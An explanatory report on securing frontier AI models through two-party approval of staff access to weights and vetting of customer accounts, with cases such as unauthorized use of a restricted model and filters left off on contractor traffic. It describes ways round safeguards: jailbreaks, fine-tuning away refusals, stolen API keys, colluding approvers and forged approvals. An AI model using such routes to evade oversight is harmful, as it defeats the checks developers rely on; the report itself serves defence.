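# Two-party authorization and account vetting for access to frontier AI models

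## What is being protected and who can reach it

The developer of a frontier AI model controls who can reach it mainly through two-party authorization and account vetting. Two-party authorization applies to staff. The computer system carries out one person's request only after a second authorized person approves it. Account vetting applies to customers. The developer checks who they are, what they want the model for and how they protect their login before unlocking abilities that it withholds from the general public. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, a definition adopted by RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, in a study of how to protect such models from theft.

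### Weights, servers and safeguards

The core of a frontier model is its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model answers. They are stored in files that run to terabytes for a leading model. Producing them accounts for nearly all the expense of building the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and close to $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from a finished copy. A thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure of its network, but RAND thought they might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

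Servers must load a model's weights before anyone can use the model. RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. Each setting has its own machines and its own staff who maintain them.

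Developers also need to protect the safeguards, meaning the refusals and automatic filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Refusals are part of the weights because developers train their models to decline, while the filters run alongside the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers for its Claude Opus 4 model, which are separate language models that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Slower monitoring afterwards is meant to catch what the classifiers missed.

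Because the filters are separate from the weights, a developer can offer the same weights at two levels of protection. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has the broader blocking filters and is on general release, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. The separation also makes theft serious, because someone who copies the weights does not get the filters, which stay on the developer's servers. The refusals trained into the model are a weak barrier too. Anthropic considers it likely that a little further training (fine-tuning) would easily bypass or remove them.

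### Staff

The people who can reach a frontier model are staff, partners and customers. Staff have the closest access to the weights, because researchers study them and engineers keep them running. Here, an insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it or has it stolen.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its study came to agree on the danger from insiders, but they disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some held that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND lists ways an attacker could gain an insider's help, including bribery, extortion and training a candidate years ahead to win a sensitive job. It also notes that recruiters can hide whom they work for and make up a cause to fit the employee's convictions. Even if every employee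 is loyal, an outsider with a stolen login can do whatever its owner could.

Anthropic's 2025 standard split insiders into two classes. "Basic" insiders have no access to the systems that process weights. "Sophisticated" insiders have standing access, which is always on, or can request time-limited access, which expires automatically. The standard covered only basic insiders, so it excluded the employees best placed to copy the weights, although Anthropic did require a second person's approval before any of them could reach the weights.

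The recent criminal cases involve information other than model weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He took more than two thousand pages on the chips and software Google uses to train and serve large models, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer noted that the charge falls under a recording statute and does not allege trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government.

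Requiring a second approver for access to the weights does little to prevent the loss of methods and know-how. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), these are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. Weights are easier to guard because they are one very large object, so a developer can limit where copies exist and watch for terabytes of data being moved out.

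### Partners

Partners are outside organizations that need some of the access staff have. Cloud companies are the most exposed, because the weights sit on their machines. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft (quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). It said everyone else reached its most capable models through an API, a connection over which software sends requests and gets answers back. Anthropic requires its hosts to match its own security controls, including protection against insiders and an approval step before a model goes live. A commentator on the forum LessWrong disputes that this is enough, arguing in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* that the staff of Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the people Anthropic has promised to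 protect its weights against.

Outside evaluators, whom developers bring in to test a model for dangerous abilities, don't have access to its weights but may face weaker safeguards than any customer. This makes their logins worth stealing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that a real attacker may put in far more effort than a test team, so testers get a head start, such as full knowledge of the defences or looser filter settings.

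Contractors have already been linked to unauthorized access. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private chat group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies, since the day the company announced it. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from details of the company's past practices that had leaked earlier. Despite the word "leaked" in the title, the group could use the model but did not obtain the model itself.

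Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 appears to describe the same episode. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarizes it, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the secret string that lets software use a model on an account's behalf. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological material. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

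### Customers

Customers send requests and receive answers without receiving the weights. RAND lists ways to approach the weights from outside, including distillation (training a second model on the first one's answers), but its experts were very unsure how feasible these were.

A malicious customer can more plausibly get help from the model, though this takes work with an ordinary account. Anthropic reasons that a model would contribute to a chemical or biological weapon mostly by assisting over a long period and many exchanges, so an attacker would need a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around the safeguards) that works repeatedly. Its testers found that experts needed considerable effort to discover one, and that some jailbreaks made the model noticeably less capable. They also found a few that might have worked, which Anthropic says it has since countered. An attacker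 using an account on which the developer has already relaxed the filters avoids both the effort and the loss of capability.

Misusing an account does less lasting damage than stealing the weights, though, because the developer can still read the traffic (within its privacy rules), restore the filters or close the account. It can't recall copied weights. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

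### From bank vaults to model weights

The idea behind two-party authorization is much older than computing. Many banks fit their vaults with two locks and give the keys to different employees, or split the combination so that nobody knows all of it. The US Air Force applies the idea to nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers can each open one of the two locks on the safe that contains the authentication codes. They must agree that the order is genuine, then simultaneously turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must do the same. Financial firms routinely have one employee enter a payment and another confirm it, a practice known as "maker-checker" or "four eyes".

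In July 2023 Anthropic proposed two-party control for AI in *Frontier Model Security*, a short post on its website, calling it "necessary to secure advanced AI systems". It cited the vault with two keys, along with review rules in manufacturing, food, medical devices and finance, the last under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. Anthropic wanted the control to cover every system that a company uses to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under the design it described, nobody has standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needs to get in asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time.

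Anthropic also wanted governments to write the practice into their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. It argued that large technology companies already worked this way and that even small laboratories could, but it named no company and gave no figures on cost. Anthropic had not finished putting the controls in place itself, and wrote in the post that it "is implementing" them. By May 2025 it reported a working system for access to weights, the narrowest and most valuable part of what it had asked for in 2023.

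Under the two-person rule in a launch centre, both officers are present throughout, and the Air Force expects each to know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrongly. In the software version, the approver usually sees a request and a stated reason, agrees, and goes back to other work while the first person carries on alone. The system, unlike a vault door, records who approved what, but the approver doesn't see what the first person does after approval.

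Neither version binds the people at the top. No second person has to approve a US president's order to launch nuclear weapons. RAND's list of threats includes an organization's own leaders agreeing, often secretly, to give an outsider access. An approver who answers to those leaders is a poor defence against this.

### The vetted account

Customer vetting borrows from "know your customer" (KYC), the duty of banks to establish who a customer is and what they intend before serving them. One part of KYC is identity verification, which establishes that an account belongs to a real, named person or organization, usually from a government ID, a live selfie or business records. It cannot show what the customer intends. Someone with a genuine passport and a plan to break into a hospital's network would pass an identity check, and only questions about purpose or a review of past conduct would give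 a reason to refuse them.

A vetted account adds a third check, on the security of the account itself. Anyone who holds an account's API key can act as the account, so checking a customer carefully does little good if the customer doesn't protect the key. When Anthropic began to exempt some customers from its biological filters in 2025, it considered organizations with which it already had a relationship, and verified that they were legitimate, had basic security in place and had kept to its usage policy. It exempted those that passed from particular filters and continued to monitor them. Shah and colleagues describe a similar policy at Google DeepMind, under which the developer can restrict a dangerous model to vetted groups and particular uses. The companies' trusted access programs, which give vetted customers fewer safeguards in a stated field such as cybersecurity, grew out of the same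 thinking.

Two-party authorization guards against an employee who turns malicious or whose login is stolen. It can fail if the second person is inattentive or colludes with the first. Vetting guards against strangers, about whom the developer knows only an email address and a payment card. It is weakest when the customer is a large organization, because the developer vets the company and the company decides which of its people get access. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 or so firms that had Mythos Preview in April 2026 probably had access to it, and that a leak "was bound to happen".

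## Deciding which staff and partner access needs a second approver

A developer cannot require a second approver for everything its staff do, because engineers change code and open files all day. The developer needs a list of the actions that could cause serious harm if one person took them alone, and a way to rank them.

### The inventory

Access to model weights is the first candidate for a second approver. Permission to read the weights is nearly as sensitive as permission to copy them off the developer's servers, since a program that can load the files can usually write them somewhere else. Most staff need neither permission, because they can use a model through an internal tool that passes requests to it, much as customers do. Anthropic's (2026) public record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes an October 2024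 plan to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights". Such tools reduce the number of people whose access needs a second approver.

Permission to change the code that serves the model is the next candidate for a second approver, because an engineer who has it could make the software copy the weights or skip the filters without ever requesting access to the weights. Anthropic's 2024 plan therefore paired multi-party authorization with compulsory code review on production software, meaning software in live use. By May 2025 Anthropic required additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, and had made particular teams responsible for the most critical parts. Its Claude model helped to review routine changes to less sensitive files. By August 2026 Claude was also writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's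 production codebases, according to The Next Web. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy checks it, possibly nobody has read it, so a two-party rule has to specify how many of the parties must be people.

A single, reversible setting can leave a large amount of traffic without safeguards. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. On these platforms, outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The cause was a flag, intended only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic.

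Anthropic later had a model search the whole period for harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. When someone first applied the flag, a second approver might have asked who would be using the platforms. Preventing the flag from staying on for eleven months would also have required an end date or a regular review of every exception still in force.

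Granting one customer an exemption has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The criteria Anthropic published in 2025 all concern the customer and don't specify who inside the company must approve an exemption or whether one person can grant it alone.

Reading customer conversations mainly harms the customer. A curious or bribed employee could learn a company's plans or a person's medical history, and a security firm's sessions might describe unfixed software flaws. Developers can't forbid staff from reading conversations, because that is how staff investigate misuse, as Anthropic's staff did with the 62 transcripts.

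The last entry on the list is easy to forget. Someone who can add approvers, or change the rules on when approval is needed, can approve their own requests through a friend or a second account. Someone who can delete the logs can hide that they did this.

### Ranking by harm and reversibility

A developer can rank these actions by how much harm one person could do and by whether it could repair the harm after finding out. Reversing the action may not repair the harm, since a developer can restore a filter in seconds but can't take back the answers the model gave while the filter was off. An action that also stops the logging should rank higher than one that leaves a record, because it can take longer to notice.

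| Action | What one person could cause | Can the developer repair it? | When to ask for a second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or reading weights | Permanent loss of the model, without its filters | No | Every time, with access that expires |
| Adding approvers or changing approval rules | Control over every other action in this table | Yes, if someone notices before the new approver acts | Every time, from outside the requester's team |
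| Stopping or deleting logs | Loss of the evidence about everything else | No | Every time |
| Changing the weights, or the code that serves the model | Hidden copying, missing filters, altered behaviour | The code, yes; what it did meanwhile, no | Every change to the sensitive parts |
| Switching off safeguards for many users | Dangerous answers to people the developer may not know | The setting, yes; the answers, no | Every time, with an end date |
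| Exempting one customer from a filter | Dangerous answers in one field to one customer | Partly, if logging continues | Each grant and each renewal |
| Reading customer conversations | Loss of privacy or business secrets | No, but usually for few customers | Bulk reading; a record of the rest |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A developer whose model adds little to what a weapon-maker could find elsewhere would put the safeguards lower, and one that serves hospitals might put conversations higher. There is little dispute about the top row. In its June 2026 framework for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) counted the unauthorized removal of weights as a "critical safety incident", along with deliberate, malicious changes to them. Tampering is the less familiar danger. An insider who alters the weights doesn't need to get terabytes of data past the network monitors, and every customer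 then uses the altered model.

### What NIST and RAND ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies draw on. Its dual authorization control requires a system to enforce approval by two authorized people for whichever privileged commands or other actions the organization chooses. NIST also suggests that organizations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and weigh the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response.

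Elsewhere in the catalogue, NIST applies dual authorization to narrower cases, including changing system components, deleting audit logs or backups, and wiping storage media. None of these controls is in the standard sets NIST recommends, even the set for high-impact systems, so an agency adopts them only if its own assessment calls for them.

NIST recommends separation of duties more firmly than dual authorization, including it in its control baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. Dual authorization requires a second person at the moment of action, while separation of duties divides permissions beforehand so that nobody has all the permissions needed to abuse a system and hide it. For example, NIST says staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit function. At an AI developer, the people who can add approvers should therefore have no control over the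 logs. Anthropic states that its security programme incorporates standards from NIST 800-53, but this does not establish which optional controls it has adopted.

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the next should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. Security level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand the standard operations of the leading hacking institutions, most of them run by states, and SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the very best of them.

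RAND's levels have since become a common reference. Google DeepMind adopted them in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, replacing its own levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard belongs to a different scale, despite the similar name, and covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3.

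### What the developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have described in the most detail how they require a second approver for access to model weights. In a June 2024 post on the security of its research infrastructure, OpenAI described an arrangement similar to Anthropic's. More than one party must approve access to storage that holds weights, through an internal service called AccessManager, and the access expires unless someone renews it.

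Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could unilaterally access the raw weights, with exceptions for business need. The restriction did not cover the core team, whose members have the most access.

The frameworks that four other companies published in 2025 were less specific about approvals. Meta's restricted a high-risk model to a core research team, without a rule on second approvers. xAI's called for security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information, but didn't specify a method. Microsoft's required stronger security for models assessed as riskier. Amazon's relied partly on its Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that its own operators cannot log in to the machines that run customers' work. Where possible, removing access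 this way is stronger than adding an approver, because nobody can persuade a colleague to grant a permission that doesn't exist. It does not help with researchers who have to work on the weights directly.

These documents deal mostly with the weights and give much less detail on who may add an approver, exempt a customer or read conversations. Developers have a reason to withhold detail, since a full list of controls would show an attacker where one person can act alone. Anthropic explained in 2024 that it kept its description of planned controls at a high level to avoid compromising its defences. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a control missing from the description is also missing in practice.

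### Basic and sophisticated insiders

Anthropic has been more open than most about which insiders its controls are meant to stop. Its 2025 standard covered "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones, who hold or can request access to systems that process weights. Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. The policy had previously excluded explicitly only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but an amended footnote extended this to all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

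Two-party authorization still applies to these employees, but Anthropic declined to promise that its controls would stop them. An engineer with a genuine task can get a conscientious colleague to approve access and then misuse it, and nobody will have broken the approval rule before the misuse.

Another control, which applies after approval, limits how fast data can leave the environments where model weights are kept. Anthropic began using such limits in 2025. Weight files are so large that a low enough limit would make a theft slow and probably set off an alarm before it was finished. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to make them that effective only over time. It was also still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

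Whether the exclusion was reasonable depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic argued in the LessWrong discussion of the company's security that the main concern for models at that level was individuals and small terrorist groups, and that security able to stop most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them. Such a group is unlikely to have recruited one of the few people with access to the weights. A rival company or a foreign state could try, and the methods RAND lists for gaining an insider's help, from bribery to long-term placement, suit an attacker with money and patience.

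Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, no longer splits insiders into basic and sophisticated, and defines neither term. Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026 and explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that lists of specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its risks, and against which attackers. The policy still commits Anthropic to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, so the controls it built around that split remain the minimum.

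Anthropic's new policy aims higher than the previous one on insiders with weight access, but commits the company to less. It recommends that once AI can replace a company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress, even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to and including the chief executive, whom ordinary approval rules rarely bind. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it alone.

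Its own plan at that stage relies more on monitoring than on approval. It intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This could catch an approved engineer who misuses access, which a second approver would miss after going back to other work. The plan depends on nobody being able to switch off the logs, which is a reason to give them a row near the top of the table.

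### What one employee can take

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took two thousand pages on AI hardware and software but no model weights. He copied the pages to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026) reports.

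Ding was meanwhile founding his own AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was there pitching the company, he had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be at the office in the United States. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

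In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven economic espionage convictions from the January 2026 verdict against Ding, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the seven convictions for trade-secret theft. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months, because he thought that range did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

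Requiring a second approver for access to the weights would have made no difference in Ding's case, because he took confidential information about the hardware and software that his job already let him see. Requiring engineers to ask a colleague before opening each design document would bring their work to a halt. It would be more practical to let them read freely but require a second person's approval to copy files in bulk or to send any to an account the company doesn't control. Ding moved his files over nearly a year, so the rule would have to count the running total as well as each transfer. It would not stop employees from memorizing or photographing what they read.

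### Cloud hosts

Anthropic's approval rules for its own employees do not cover the staff of its cloud hosts. The controls that hosts must match under the 2025 standard include two forms of second approval, which are code review by more than one person and approval of a model before it goes live. The standard does not specifically require a second approver when a host's technician seeks access to the machines that run the model.

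The dispute on LessWrong began over those technicians and their bosses. Oliver Habryka, who thinks Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy, pointed out that it had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. He argued that Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete with Anthropic in AI, and that such a team at one of them, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to machines that hold copies of the weights. Jason Clinton replied for Anthropic that the company applied its protections in every environment, with no exceptions for cloud hosts, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. He later pointed to the May 2025 amendment. Karnofsky made the same argument at more length, saying that the amendment had put Habryka's scenario out of scope because people at the cloud companies with authorized access were insiders.

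Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading would put two or three thousand people out of scope, while readers expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. They disagreed because the policy's definition covered anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who can log in to the right machine but has no reason to use the files on it. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with permission to use the weights themselves, and he admitted that he wasn't sure why the text had the broader wording.

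Both men thought a theft of this kind unlikely. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the following year. Karnofsky doubted that their executives would back one unless AI became far more capable. The wording still matters in practice. If a host's technicians count as insiders, a developer should find out whether the host requires a second approval before they can access the machines, and who gives it. If they count as outsiders, the developer has to assume that some of them are hostile and protect the weights from anyone who can touch the hardware.

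Version 3.4 of the policy omits the definition, which removes the contradiction but doesn't answer Habryka's question. Anthropic does hint at an answer there, suggesting that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. By that reasoning, a cloud host that joined such a regime would no longer count as a likely thief. Until then, the host's staff remain a potential threat, and Anthropic neither hires nor supervises them.

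### Vendors

The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came through a smaller kind of partner. The group's access started on 7 April, and Bloomberg reported it on 21 April, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the group still had access when the story appeared, so the access lasted two weeks or slightly more. That matches Anthropic's August account of what appears to be the same incident.

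Anthropic did not enforce a limit on its side on which models a vendor's credentials could reach. It restricted the model to chosen organizations, but people could get around that restriction through the vendor's environment. In the incident Anthropic described in August, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, and no system stopped them.

Two-party authorization alone would not have helped, because it applies to access requests and these users did not need to make one. The developer first has to block every vendor account from every restricted model by default, so that connecting a vendor to a model becomes a deliberate step that a second person can review. Anthropic also did not detect the problem it described in August on its own, but learned of it from an outside tip.

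Anthropic had also relied on outside vendors to vet the roughly 50,000 contractors on its human feedback platforms, and it found that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It concluded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a vendor job testing its models for dangerous behaviour. When a vendor's employee requests access, the approver at Anthropic relies on the vendor's vetting of that person, so the approval can be no more reliable than that vetting.

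## Handling a staff request for access

In May 2025, Anthropic described how its employees get access to model weights. The employee signs in with a physical security key, justifies the request and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. By February 2026, Anthropic also required a second employee's approval for "other sensitive resources", which it did not name. Two-party approval was still among the ten weight-security controls in its August 2026 risk report, according to rud.is, although the public version hides caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

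### From sign-in to log entry

Suppose an engineer needs to load a model's weights to find out why it gives garbled answers on a new type of chip. She first signs in by touching her security key, which works only with particular web domains, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. Anthropic also allows only devices it manages and has approved to sign in to systems containing weights, requires privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour, and blocks sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. A stolen session token should therefore be useless on the thief's own machine. These measures don't stop the engineer herself, or an intruder who controls her laptop while she is signed in.

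She then has to give a reason. Anthropic has not published what form the reason takes. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends a reference that software can check, such as a bug number or customer case, because free text is much harder to verify automatically. At Google, for example, the system can confirm that payment details belong to the customer in the case that a support employee cites. For sufficiently sensitive services, Google (2024) requires the reason to refer to an emergency in progress.

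Requiring a checkable reason stops idle browsing and forces an intruder to find real work that would explain the request. It does little to stop an engineer who can open a ticket and then cite it. A developer could close that gap by accepting only tickets that someone else opened or assigned.

Approval by a second person mainly stops an attacker who has taken over one account. The attacker must either compromise another person or disguise the request well enough to pass review. Barrett and colleagues add that it catches honest mistakes and deters employees who would risk discipline. Anthropic requires approval at the time of the request. Many organizations require it only when someone joins a group that has access, so an attacker who steals a member's login months later inherits the old approval, and no colleague gets a chance to ask why the engineer wants the weights today.

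The expiry removes permissions that people no longer need, for instance after they change projects. In Google's version, called "access on demand", an engineer is eligible for a role but has none of its powers until a colleague approves a temporary grant. For the expiry to fully end her access, the system also has to close her open connections and cancel any tokens she obtained during the grant.

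The log entry lets investigators reconstruct who asked for access, who agreed and why, but it doesn't stop anything at the time. It also doesn't show what the engineer did with the access. Barrett and colleagues want logs that capture specific actions, down to the exact file someone installed. A note that the engineer opened an interactive session reveals little, because she can type any command in it. They also warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record such sessions.

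### What expiry saves

Temporary grants reduce the time during which staff accounts can reach the weights. For example, with invented numbers, if 40 engineers have standing access, their accounts can reach the weights for 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 account-hours a year. If the same engineers instead receive 600 four-hour grants a year between them, the total is 2,400 account-hours, 146 times less.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Account-hours a year | Reduction |
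|---|---|---|
| 40 engineers with standing access | 350,400 | none |
| One eight-hour grant per engineer on each of 230 working days | 73,600 | about 5 times |
| 600 grants of 24 hours | 14,400 | about 24 times |
| 600 grants of four hours | 2,400 | 146 times |

Temporary grants reduce exposure mostly because staff rarely request access. Six hundred requests a year among 40 engineers is 15 each, or a little over one a month. If researchers need the weights every day, temporary grants reduce exposure only about fivefold and produce 9,200 approvals a year, which approvers would soon grant without much scrutiny. A developer would then gain more by giving researchers tools that don't require direct access to the weights.

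Account-hours measure how long a thief with a stolen login could reach the weights without anyone's approval. They are a poor measure of the danger from an insider, who can pick the moment and request a grant with a good reason. How much an insider can take during a grant depends on how fast data can leave. Copying a two-terabyte model during a four-hour grant requires about 140 megabytes a second. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second, only 144 gigabytes could leave, or 7% of the file. The total copied across grants also has to be limited, because 14 such grants would be enough to take the whole model.

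Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how long its grants last. Google's typically last less than a day. A short grant suits a quick inspection, but an engineer who debugs all day would have to renew a four-hour grant at least once, and the approver would have to approve the same access again each time. It seems better to set the length by task, with a low maximum for any permission that allows copying, than to use one length for everyone.

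### Who approves

Anthropic referred to asking "a coworker" in 2023 and "a second employee" in 2026, but neither phrase specifies which colleagues qualify. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the company's AccessManager service sends each request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. The main candidates for approver differ in what they know.

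| Approver | What they are well placed to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Peer on the same team | Whether the task is real and needs the weights | Friendship, and the expectation of a favour in return |
| Manager | Whether this person should be doing this task | May not follow the technical detail |
| Owner of the model or system | Whether a narrower permission would do | Few people, so requests may wait |
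| Security team | Whether the request fits a suspicious pattern across the company | Little knowledge of the task |

Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar choice between peers and a central team for reviewing access afterwards. Peers have the context to notice even a well-disguised action, such as a coworker repeatedly opening a resource they don't seem to need. A central team can connect small oddities across departments that each department would dismiss. At Google, teams review their own emergency access and a central group looks for intruders. The same division would work for approving access in advance, with a colleague who knows the system approving each request and the security team examining a sample.

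Any of these choices can fail if an engineer doesn't feel able to refuse a request from a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team after the fact, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals. They consider the system of little value unless people can say no. A developer can reduce the pressure further by never sending a request to someone who reports to the requester.

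It also matters who picks the approver. Suppose 20 people can approve access to the weights and one of them would help a thief. A thief who can choose the approver will choose that person. If approvers are assigned at random, the thief has a 1 in 20 chance of getting that person on each request. Someone who can withdraw a request and try again would have a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts, so a resubmitted request has to go to the same approver, and the security team should see every refusal. A random approver may know nothing about the task, but drawing at random from people who know the system and work on another team would keep most of the benefit.

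### What the approver sees, and on which device

The approver can judge only what appears in the request. If the engineer asks for "access to the weights" and gets a session in which she can type any command, the approver has agreed to everything she could do in it. Barrett and colleagues prefer small functions that each do one thing, because an approver can be much more confident about a narrow action. In the example of the garbled answers, the approver would see the ticket that reported the fault and that the engineer wants to load one named model onto one test machine for four hours, with no permission to copy it. The approver would also benefit from seeing her recent requests, since a fifth request in a week might look odd even if the first did not.

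Google found another weakness in approval by two people. The requester and the approver both use centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to take over several, then make a request from one and approve it from another. A classic remedy is to give people a second, more secure workstation for sensitive work, but Google found the extra machines expensive and hard to sustain. It prefers to use a phone with restricted apps and network connections. When an engineer makes a risky request from her workstation, the phone displays it for her to confirm, and a separate service then sends the production system a cryptographically signed approval. Google calls this three-factor authorization.

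Phone confirmation protects against an attacker who controls many workstations, but not against a malicious engineer, who would confirm her own request. Barrett and colleagues therefore combine phone confirmation by the requester with ordinary web approval by a second person, which they describe as a very strong defence with relatively little overhead. A malicious engineer who has also broken into a colleague's workstation could still confirm on her own phone and forge the colleague's approval. Asking the approver to use a phone too would prevent this, and at 600 requests a year the extra effort would be small. Anthropic's 2025 description mentions the physical key but no separate device for approving requests. A key proves that its holder is present, but has no screen to show what they are approving.

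### Google's removal of people from production

Google has gone beyond approving logins and tried to make them unnecessary. Its Zero Touch Prod project requires that every change to live systems be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made through an audited emergency route. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), two Google engineers, gave two reasons for this in their conference talk *Zero Touch Prod*. An engineer can take down a live service by accident, by mistyping the name of a cluster or pasting a command into the wrong window, and an engineer, or an attacker posing as one, can do it on purpose.

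Engineers still need to run some commands, so Google built what it calls safe proxies. Instead of logging in to a server, the engineer sends the command to an intermediate program. In Google's example, an administrator wants to stop a running job. The program logs the request, checks that she belongs to the administrators' group, and, because the command is sensitive, waits for approval from someone in a separate group of leads. Then it runs the command and returns the result. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, can run without approval, which reduces the number of approval requests.

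Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of all the outages it evaluated. The estimate doesn't cover theft, and it credits the whole project, of which a second person's approval is only one part. Still, it suggests that a developer could justify some of the cost by reliability alone. The proxies need maintenance, rely on a policy file that can contain errors, and create a central point whose failure would stop everyone working. Google runs several copies to reduce that last risk.

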